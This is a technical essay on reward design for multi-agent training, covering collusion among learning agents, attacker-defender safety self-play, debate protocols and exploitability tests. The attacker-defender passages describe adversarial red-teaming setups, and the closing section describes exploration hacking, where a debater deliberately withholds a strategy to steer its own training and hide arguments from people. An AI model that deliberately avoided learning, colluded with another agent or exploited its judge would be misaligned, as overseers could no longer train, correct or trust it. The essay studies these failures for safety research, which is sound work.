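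This calculation applies only if debaters can observe what happened in earlier rounds and give weight to rewards in later ones. If training treats every debate as a separate episode, the discount factor between debates is effectively zero. But rewarding each turn, as Demski's scoring rule does, creates a repeated game within a single debate.

### Whether learning agents punish each other

Training may not produce an agreement even when one is possible in theory. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulated markets, where two learning sellers do better by keeping prices high and consumers do worse. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that simple Q-learning sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted this as a sign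 that the sellers had learned to punish defection.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume this interpretation is correct and design a reward rule to prevent retaliatory collusion. They start from the economist Dilip Abreu's general version of the condition above. An agreement holds if the gain from breaking it never exceeds the loss from the resulting punishment. Carrying out the punishment must also be worthwhile, or nobody would believe the threat.

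Their method reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how differently the agent acts after its opponent cooperates than after its opponent defects. An agent that always plays the competitive strategy loses no reward. Under their assumptions, if the deduction is large enough, no outcome that depends on threats is stable. They also report that the method substantially reduced collusion in simulations of price competition and quantity competition.

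*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) provides more direct evidence of punishment. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, and every sale lowered the price for both. In all ten trained pairs, the agents sold more slowly at first than the equilibrium predicts, and both ended up with lower costs. To find a profitable deviation, the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule. They then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation. Its partner sold faster over the next four periods, which cost the deviating agent more than it had gained. This happened in every pair, whichever agent deviated. The partner's average payoff hardly changed.

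*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), challenges the evidence from pricing. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in a close copy of Calvano and colleagues' market and reproduced the pattern of price cut, retaliation and recovery. They then switched off learning and examined the strategies themselves:

- When they forced a seller to raise its price, which a partner in a cartel should welcome, the rival responded with the same kind of price cut in 960 pairs.
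- In 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so the recovery would have followed any disturbance.
- The usual test deviation, a price cut lasting one period, lost money in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, which they calculated exactly against a partner free to respond, raised profits by 17.5% on average.
- When they matched sellers from different pairs, an index of collusion that runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

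They conclude that prices stayed high because the sellers never tried the profitable deviations, not because retaliation made deviating unprofitable. The audit shows why one failed deviation is weak evidence of deterrence, and Koulouris and Campajola's result rests on one deviation. The audit doesn't refute that result, because they used a different game and a different learning algorithm.

Agents may not need memory to collude. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) studies two owners who each choose how often their Q-learning algorithm tries random actions. The algorithms then play the same game repeatedly, but cannot base their actions on earlier rounds. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium between the owners, both earn more than the competitive payoff. In the simulations, the owners choose more random exploration than would be best for them jointly,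 which weakens the collusion but doesn't eliminate it.

The proof covers symmetric games in which mutual cooperation gives higher rewards than mutual competition, each player always prefers a more cooperative opponent, and mutual competition is a strict equilibrium. If silence counts as cooperation, the debate meets these conditions with *c* = 0.5 but not with *c* = 0, because mutual silence and mutual criticism then both give a reward of 0.

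These studies give different explanations for why the agents collude, and they involve small agents in artificial markets, so we can't use them to predict how often language models would collude in a debate. The explanation still matters for choosing a remedy. If debaters collude through threats, hiding earlier rounds or penalising retaliation should help, but if they never discover that criticism earns more reward, both may fail. Regularly changing partners looks more promising, although in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, sellers with new partners partly recovered their high profits once they resumed learning. Zero-sum rewards remove the shared gain from collusion, whatever would have sustained it.

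### Attackers and defenders

Safety training for language models allows a more practical comparison because researchers have tried both kinds of reward on similar tasks. In these games, the attacker rewrites an existing request to provoke a bad reply from the defender. Some requests are harmful and others are harmless, and the defender should help only with the harmless ones.

The main rewards in Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, are zero-sum. The defender is rewarded for a safe reply and penalised for a harmful one. It is also rewarded for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and penalised for the reverse. The attacker gets the negative of both amounts. The researchers chose these rewards because they proved that the defender is safe at equilibrium. A single model plays both roles,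 which saves computation.

Two additions make the total rewards no longer zero-sum. Both players gain or lose reward depending on whether they use the required format, and the attacker gains reward for preserving the intent of the original request. An attacker trained against a fixed defender preserved that intent only about 60% of the time by the end of training.

For a 14-billion-parameter model, Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 16.9% to 8.0%, compared with 12.2% when only the defender trained. The model also complied with slightly fewer harmless requests in one test, 96.9% instead of 99.2%. These results include extra training on ordinary conversations. Without it, a measure of conversational quality fell from 36.9 to 21.0, and it fell almost as far when only the defender trained. The reward could explain the drop, because a meaningless reply to a harmless request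 is neither harmful nor a refusal and so can earn the defender full reward.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. A judge rates how harmful each reply is from 1 to 5. The attacker's reward is that rating converted to a number between 0 and 1, and the defender gets 1 minus that number. The researchers argue that opposed rewards stabilise training and prevent both players from improving their scores together. One model again plays both roles, and it also revisits cases it handled badly.

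On a seven-billion-parameter model, the success rates of six kinds of attack fell from between 39% and 95% to 3% or less. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge also fell, from 79.5% to 72.6%. The model refused 25.3% of safe prompts in a test of excessive caution, though the other defences tested refused more. Because the training requests are all harmful, a defender that refused everything would get full reward, and only the starting model's existing tendencies discourage this.

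In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) reject zero-sum rewards for this task, pointing out that an attacker rewarded for every failure of the defender could win by making it produce gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The table compares the two schemes for a harmful request, using illustrative rewards. In training, a judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one.

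| Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe alternative** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Harmful help** | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Gibberish** | −1 | +1 | −1 |

AdvGame's rule in effect penalises both players equally for gibberish. It doesn't cause a reversal, because neither a good attack nor a good reply makes gibberish more likely. It also gives the players no reason to go easy on each other, since their rewards add up to 0 for every coherent reply. Rewards that are not zero-sum therefore need not encourage collusion.

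Paulus and colleagues also argue that the game has exactly one equilibrium. In their argument, the defender's best reply can depend on whether the original request was harmful, but the defender sees only the rewritten request. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for each, as in the inspection game.

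### What the comparison says about the reward rule

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame against Self-RedTeam. For each of three collections of fixed attacks, the table gives the percentage that succeeded against a seven-billion-parameter model, so lower is better. The last three rows each show AdvGame with one feature changed.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
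| **Self-RedTeam** | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| **AdvGame with numerical scores and a standard algorithm** | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| **AdvGame** | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| **Attacker learns only the format** | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| **Judge scores replies one at a time** | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| **Latest models generate the training data** | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam here, but the two methods differ in more than their reward rules. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam uses numerical scores and keeps the separate rewards and weights. It achieves only part of the improvement, which could come from the separate weights rather than the separate rewards. AdvGame also normally generates training data with a running average of recent models. Without that average, it does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three collections, even though its reward rule is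 unchanged. The experiment therefore supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the separate rewards contributed.

The results also vary between models and tests. On a Llama model, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN (42.0% against 32.3%). In one test, the model's compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.8% before training to 69.9% with AdvGame and 72.8% with Self-RedTeam.

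Whether the players should share weights is a separate question, and the evidence on it conflicts. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Sharing weights could also teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks. They gave the players separate weights, and for the Llama experiments they started the attacker from a version without safety training, because the ordinary version refused to attack. But when Wang and colleagues removed the shared model from their system, the success rates of the six attacks rose from 1.3–3.0% to 4.9–7.1%.

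Zero-sum rewards require some care when the attacker and defender share weights. Wang and colleagues' written objective adds the attacker's reward, multiplied by a constant, to the defender's. If the constant is 1, the sum is always 1, so maximising it directly would teach the model nothing. With a smaller constant, the model could raise the sum by making deliberately weak attacks. The training algorithm therefore has to credit each role's text only with that role's reward. Self-RedTeam also normalises rewards separately for each role and reports that this was critical.

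### Adding penalties to a zero-sum core

Kenton and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding two penalties to their vote-share rule. One enforces the word limit for critics. The other sets either player's whole reward to −1 if that player's private reasoning doesn't follow the required format. The opponent gains nothing from either penalty.

The format penalty is harsh enough to avoid one problem with unclear debates. Losing the vote completely gives a player 0, so a player facing defeat would only do worse by breaking the format. On a scale where a win is +1 and a loss is −1, the penalty equals a payoff of −3. An honest player can avoid this penalty entirely, but a critic pointing out a flaw that is hard to explain always risks an unclear result.

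It also makes sense not to credit the critic's word-limit penalty to the solution's writer. If the writer received whatever the critic lost, it would gain by writing solutions that take many words to criticise. The two players' rewards still add up to 1 whenever both follow the rules, whoever wins, so they gain nothing by holding back together.

Training with the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy, and debate at its peak closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and that figure. The judge's verdicts kept roughly their original reliability for much longer with a critic than without one. The model learned to exploit a weaker judge's errors sooner, but adding a round in which the writer could reply made up for this. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. They think that players without limits will probably learn to exploit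 the judge by default. The zero-sum part of the reward did not prevent this, because a critic that deceives the judge gains exactly what the writer loses.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Zero-sum rewards suit contests in which one player's loss should count as the other's gain, such as a verdict on who is right. The case for them is strongest when the same players meet repeatedly, or when the designer would struggle to notice both players holding back. They also simplify the analysis. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and each player's equilibrium strategies are best responses to all of the other's equilibrium strategies. Debaters therefore can't settle into a worse equilibrium, as they could with a shared penalty between 0.9 and 1.

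Separate rewards are better when one player can defeat the other in a way that helps nobody, for example with gibberish. Another example is the task writer that earned the most by setting impossible tasks, because rewarding it for the learner's failure made the game zero-sum. Separate rewards also suit players with different jobs, provided the designer checks what each could gain by colluding with the other.

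In many games, the designer can keep the contest zero-sum and add separate penalties for conduct. Such a penalty is fairly safe if a player can avoid it while behaving as intended, if the designer can tell who incurred it, and if the players' combined reward is no higher when both hold back. The format penalty meets all three conditions. The word limit meets the last two but can fail the first, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. A shared penalty for an unclear debate fails all three in the hard-to-explain example. A designer who still wants one should keep it well below the size at which criticism no longer raises the critic's reward, score each debate separately and change the debaters' partners often.

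## Testing a proposed reward rule by training against it

When a game is too large to solve, a designer can train players under the proposed rule and measure their exploitability, which is how much they could still gain by switching to best responses.

### Exploitability in the simplified debate

Suppose that after training under the original rule, Alice gives a sound answer half the time and Bob challenges half the time. Alice then averages +0.25 and Bob −0.25. If Alice gave only sound answers, she would average 0.5, a gain of 0.25. If Bob instead challenged every answer, he would average 0, also a gain of 0.25. Exploitability is the average of the two gains, which is 0.25 here and zero at equilibrium.

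*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this definition for any number of players. The calculation is simpler in zero-sum games because the players' current payoffs cancel. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula equivalent to averaging the two best-response payoffs, which again gives (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

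The shortcut fails once the designer adds a penalty for challenging. If Bob loses 3 points for each challenge, his best response to Alice's current strategy is never to challenge, which earns him −0.5. Alice's best response still earns 0.5, so the two values cancel, the shortcut gives zero, and the players appear to be at equilibrium. But Bob currently averages −1.75 and could gain 1.25, while Alice could gain 0.25, so the correct figure is (0.25 + 1.25)/2 = 0.75. A designer who adds a penalty to a zero-sum game therefore also has to check the code that measures distance from equilibrium.

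Exploitability shows only whether the players have learned what the rule rewards, so it can be low even when the rule is bad. With the fee of 3, it is zero at the equilibrium where every answer is flawed and Bob challenges none of them. As in a sweep, the designer therefore has to measure the intended behaviour separately, for example by the share of planted flaws that the critic points out.

### Training under the old and new rules

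The test starts with two sets of training runs from the same initial model, one under the old rule and one under the new. If the critics trained under the new rule point out fewer planted flaws, and this happens across several runs, the new rule is the likely cause.

Players in zero-sum games often circle around an equilibrium without settling on it, so testing a single snapshot of them can give misleading results. In *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained bidders in a simulated takeover auction. The final versions had an average exploitability of 0.052, but averaging the network's weights over the second half of training reduced this to 0.026. A designer should therefore test several late versions of each player, or an average of them.

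Matches between the old and new players cannot replace measuring exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues used a standard method to train a player for Leduc poker, a very small poker game. The trained player lost to a near-equilibrium player by 0.72 points per game, but a best response would have beaten it by about 2.4. It was slightly more exploitable than a player that acted at random.

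A designer probably doesn't need a specialised training algorithm for these runs. Rudolph and colleagues compared algorithms over 7,000 training runs, using five games for which they could compute exploitability exactly. The algorithms designed for such games did no better than general-purpose ones. All five games were zero-sum board or dice games, so the result may not apply to debates between language models.

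### Training a fresh opponent against a frozen player

To estimate exploitability in a large game, the designer freezes one player and trains a new opponent against it. Because the frozen player no longer adapts, training the opponent is an ordinary learning problem. The difference between the new opponent's reward and the current opponent's reward estimates how much the current opponent could gain by changing its strategy. The designer then repeats the process with the roles swapped.

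The main weakness of this test is that training may not find the best response, so, apart from sampling error, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. A weak opponent makes that bound too low to be useful. When Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a poker player that always calls, the opponent found only 69% of the exact exploitability, while a simpler search using hand-written poker knowledge found 99%. Against a player that acted at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the search found 65%.

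Different training methods miss different weaknesses, so it makes sense to try several. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents by different methods and keeps the one that gains the most. The designer should then score that opponent on new games, because the highest of three noisy scores is partly luck and may even exceed the true exploitability.

The designer can also check the method on players whose exploitability is known. Naboulsi made such players by mixing equilibrium bids with random ones. The trained opponent gave estimates of 0.903 for a true exploitability of 0.900 and 0.039 for 0.043, but only 0.011 for 0.020. The auction becomes harder when each bidder receives more private signals about the target's value. With three signals instead of one, the estimate for a true exploitability of 0.05 was 0.028, and estimates were reliable only above about 0.10.

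With eight signals, the auction was too large for exact calculation. The fresh opponents gained nothing measurable from the trained bidders, which Naboulsi interprets as exploitability below about 0.04. Given the results with three signals, "below about 0.1" seems safer. The opponents weren't weak, since they exploited random bidders almost completely, and doubling their training and enlarging their networks did not change their results against the reference bidders. But the test could easily miss a reversal as small as the −0.01 in Kovařík's example.

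A designer can test for a reversal more directly by keeping Alice frozen, making Bob criticise in half of the debates and stay silent in the other half, and comparing his average rewards. The difference estimates the margin without requiring Bob to discover which earns more. Clumsy criticism can earn less than silence even under a good rule, so the criticisms should come from a person or the strongest model available.

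How long the fresh opponent takes to learn is also informative. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one rare weakness and a player that always resigns are equally exploitable, although the first is much harder to beat. Similarly, a critic might need a week of training to discover that staying silent increases its reward, which matters less in a one-day run than in a one-month run.

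### Building a payoff table from trained players

Each fresh opponent tests only one frozen player. To see which strategies might survive together, the designer can collect the players from all the runs, have them play each other, and put the average payoffs in a table. This table is an empirical game, which the designer can solve like the small games in earlier sections. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) describes using whole styles of play as strategies in the table, instead of individual moves. For a debate, these styles might include "criticises every flaw" and "criticises only obvious flaws".

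*Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) used this method to study whether participants in a network protocol had an incentive to follow its rules. It recommends starting with the most important strategies and adding more as the results suggest them. Policy-space response oracles automate the process:

1. Solve the current table for an equilibrium.
2. Train a new player against the opponents' equilibrium mixture.
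3. If it earns more than the existing strategies, add it to the table and repeat.

In zero-sum games, exploitability eventually falls to zero if every new player is an exact best response. But Rudolph and colleagues warn that this can take many rounds, each requiring a full training run.

Payoff tables are especially useful for testing reward rules because the designer can reuse the same games. If the records show who won, whether the result was unclear and how many words each debater used, the designer can recalculate every payoff for any penalty size without running another debate. Only the search for new best responses requires more training.

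The payoffs in the table are estimates, so the equilibrium found from them may be wrong. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives an example with three bidders and three strategies, where each distinct combination was simulated 10,000 times. That would be too few simulations for the debate in which both sides have a hard-to-explain flaw to point out. At a penalty of 0.95, criticism has a margin of about −0.005 against a silent opponent and +0.005 against a critic. With 10,000 debates per cell, the standard error of each margin is about 0.014, so the table could easily omit one of the two equilibria or show a false one.

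*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) shows that a player's possible gain from switching depends on the payoffs of all its strategies, but only against strategies that the opponent uses at the estimated equilibrium. If each of those payoffs is accurate to within 0.01, the player can gain at most 0.02, plus any error in solving the payoff table, by switching to another strategy in the table. The designer can therefore spend most of the simulations on estimating those payoffs.

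That bound doesn't cover strategies missing from the table. If none of the trained critics can expose a certain kind of flaw, the table may have an equilibrium in which the flaw goes unchallenged. The pricing algorithms that never tried profitable price cuts had the same problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, is a harder case for these tests. It has precise theoretical guarantees, and two researchers have since tried to train language models to play it.

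The protocol addresses the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. In recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob chooses one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed point is simple enough for a person to judge. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. He therefore knows that one of the ten subclaims is false but can't tell which. If he guesses at each of three levels, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. An honest critic therefore usually loses, even though both players know that Alice is wrong.

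In the new protocol, Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
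4. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from those probabilities and works out what they imply about the main claim. Alice gains if this shows that Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

The rounds count down from *d* to 0. In round *k*, Alice receives

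*r*ᵏ × *a* × (implied answer − Bob's earlier probability),

where *a* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the implied answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Bob gave the final subclaim a probability of 0.9, Alice said this was too high and the human judges it false, she receives 0.9. Alice also receives *r*ᵈ⁺¹ at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Bob always receives the negative of her reward, so the game is zero-sum.

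Now Bob can handle the false claim about the prime number. He gives a probability near zero that the number is prime, then says that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with probability one tenth for each. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She can't locate the flaw either, so she can't exploit it. If she picks a range, it probably contains no factor, but Bob's estimate is off by only one tenth.

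### The honest prover's guaranteed reward

The size of the rewards depends on *ρ*, which measures how fragile an argument is. If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors are related. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. Overturning that majority requires a quarter of the favourable studies, or one sixth of all studies, to be flawed. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 10, since a single error defeats it.

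The depth *d* is the number of times the debate can split a claim before a human judges what remains. The protocol sets *r* to 1/*ρ*, so later rounds are worth more. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the opening reward is 1/256, and the most Alice can win or lose in the next four rounds is 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

By the completeness result, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, which is 1/256 in this example. This assumes that she can answer every subclaim that might arise, that her argument is stable enough for the chosen *ρ*, and that the human judges the final subclaims correctly. The increasing rewards protect her from a dishonest Bob. If he misstates his first probability by 0.5, he reduces her opening reward by 0.5/256, but she can then win 0.5/64 by pointing out the inconsistency. He can hide the error by spreading it over the subclaims, but this only postpones the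 loss to a round with larger rewards.

The soundness result limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any fixed Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most her share of correct answers times 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. This holds even if her arguments are unstable, so instability doesn't make the protocol less safe. It does make the protocol less useful, because a correct but fragile argument loses. The current proof dates from a July 2026 revision. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

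The soundness result is of limited use in training for two reasons. First, the computation Bob needs grows as 8 to the power of the number of subclaims per round, a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Second, the result shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training may not find him. The proof constructs him using a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice.

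The two results together imply that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium in which she commits first. This requires that at most a fraction *ε*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ of questions break the assumption about answerable subclaims, and likewise for the assumption about stable subclaims. For a guarantee of 95% accuracy with *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the limit for each assumption is about one question in 25,600. Few realistic sets of questions are likely to meet this limit.

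### Adding a length or format penalty

Against a strong Bob, an honest Alice earns 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ and an Alice who is always wrong earns almost nothing, so the margin for honesty is about 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹. The last column of the table shows roughly how many debates it takes to distinguish the honest Alice's reward from zero, assuming that a single debate's payoff has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| *ρ* | *d* | Guaranteed reward | Debates needed |
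|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 0.125 | 64 |
| **4** | 2 | 0.0156 | 4,100 |
| **4** | 3 | 0.0039 | 66,000 |
| **10** | 3 | 0.0001 | 100 million |

A modest penalty can easily outweigh such a margin. Suppose the designer deducts 1 point from Alice for breaking the required format, about what Kenton and colleagues' format rule would deduct from a player with a reward near zero. If honest arguments are longer and break the format in 1.5% of debates, compared with 1% for dishonest ones, honesty loses an extra 0.005 points per debate on average. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, this exceeds the margin of 0.0039 and causes a reversal. A length penalty of only 0.01 does the same if honest arguments exceed the limit in 70% of debates and dishonest ones in 30%.

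The designer could avoid this by multiplying the debate rewards by 256 before subtracting any penalties, which makes the penalties relatively small again. The multiplication doesn't make the margin easier to detect, because it multiplies the noise too.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training succeeded. This requires many debates when the margin is small, and the designer must record the debate reward separately from any penalties. Bob must also play close to his best response, because a dishonest Alice can earn a high payoff against a weak Bob. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. A designer can test whether this was enough by freezing Alice and training a fresh Bob against her.

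### An attempt to train the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same one-billion-parameter model, and further runs used models with three and eight billion parameters. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge.

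The researchers trained the estimator for up to 100 iterations to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover every five iterations, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model barely changed. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5.

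Guan and Hou conclude, reasonably, that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. Their abstract also says that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, including ones that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover changed too little to count as convergence. It was updated every five iterations, so it had at most 20 chances to learn in the main run. This is evidence that learning failed, and it doesn't show whether the rewards favoured honesty or dishonesty.

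The researchers list small models, shallow debates and little computing power among the likely causes of the failure, but they also call it structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiments can't separate these explanations. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete only 120 iterations.

The experiment also used a different reward rule from the protocol's. The estimator was trained on the judge's verdict on each subclaim, whereas the protocol uses the judge only in the last round and otherwise checks Bob's probabilities against each other. Even a successful run would therefore have provided little evidence about the original incentives.

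In a faithful version of the protocol, a persistently negative reward would be a useful warning that the prover, Alice, had not learned even a simple strategy. She can always say that Bob's probability is "about right". She then receives nothing in the later rounds and can't lose the opening reward, so she averages at least zero.

### Telling failed learning from reversed incentives

When the intended behaviour doesn't appear, the designer needs to know whether the players failed to learn it or learned to avoid it, because more training may solve the first problem but will usually make the second worse.

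| Check | Failed learning | Reversed incentives |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes in the player during training** | Small or erratic | Steadily away from the intended behaviour |
| **Reward against a frozen opponent** | Flat | Rises as the behaviour disappears |
| **Making the player show the behaviour** | Earns more reward | Earns less reward |
| **Starting with a player that already shows it** | The behaviour remains or drifts | Training removes it |
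| **Training under the old rule** | Often fails too | The behaviour appears |

The most informative check is to make the player show the behaviour and see what it earns, because the result doesn't depend on the player learning it. In prover-estimator debate, the designer could write honest arguments for questions with known answers and see what they earn against a frozen estimator. If honest arguments earn more than dishonest ones and the prover still doesn't learn to make them, the training is at fault. If they earn less, the designer should first check that the judge and estimator are working properly, since a fault in either could cause this even under a sound rule.

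If players learn under the old rule but not the new one, the reason may be only that the new rule weakens the learning signal. Rescaling the rewards, as in the Pong experiment, can reveal this.

Guan and Hou propose a sensible order for future experiments. They would first make the judge's verdicts reliable, then check that the prover's subclaims make sense, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would then train the prover against a frozen estimator, and finally train both together. Each stage removes one possible explanation for a flat result. They would leave obfuscated arguments until everything else works.

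A capable model could also deliberately avoid learning. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe to use for AI research inside a company. Their argument assumes that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. Training may instead stop at a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't help but larger ones might. They think the most likely reason is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

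Exploration hacking can look like ordinary failed learning, because in both cases the reward levels off and the behaviour never appears. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence that the models are not missing out on high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward the best one earns. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall much, they count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. They don't yet know how to get robust guarantees, and they call this a major gap in their argument.

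Freezing Alice and training Bob against her seems a better test of Bob, because if her reward falls, he had been missing a good reply. The designer can freeze Bob and train Alice to find out what she has been missing. Either test can fail if the player being trained still avoids the winning strategy, and training the same model for longer may not change that. A new player built from a different model is less likely to avoid the same strategy.
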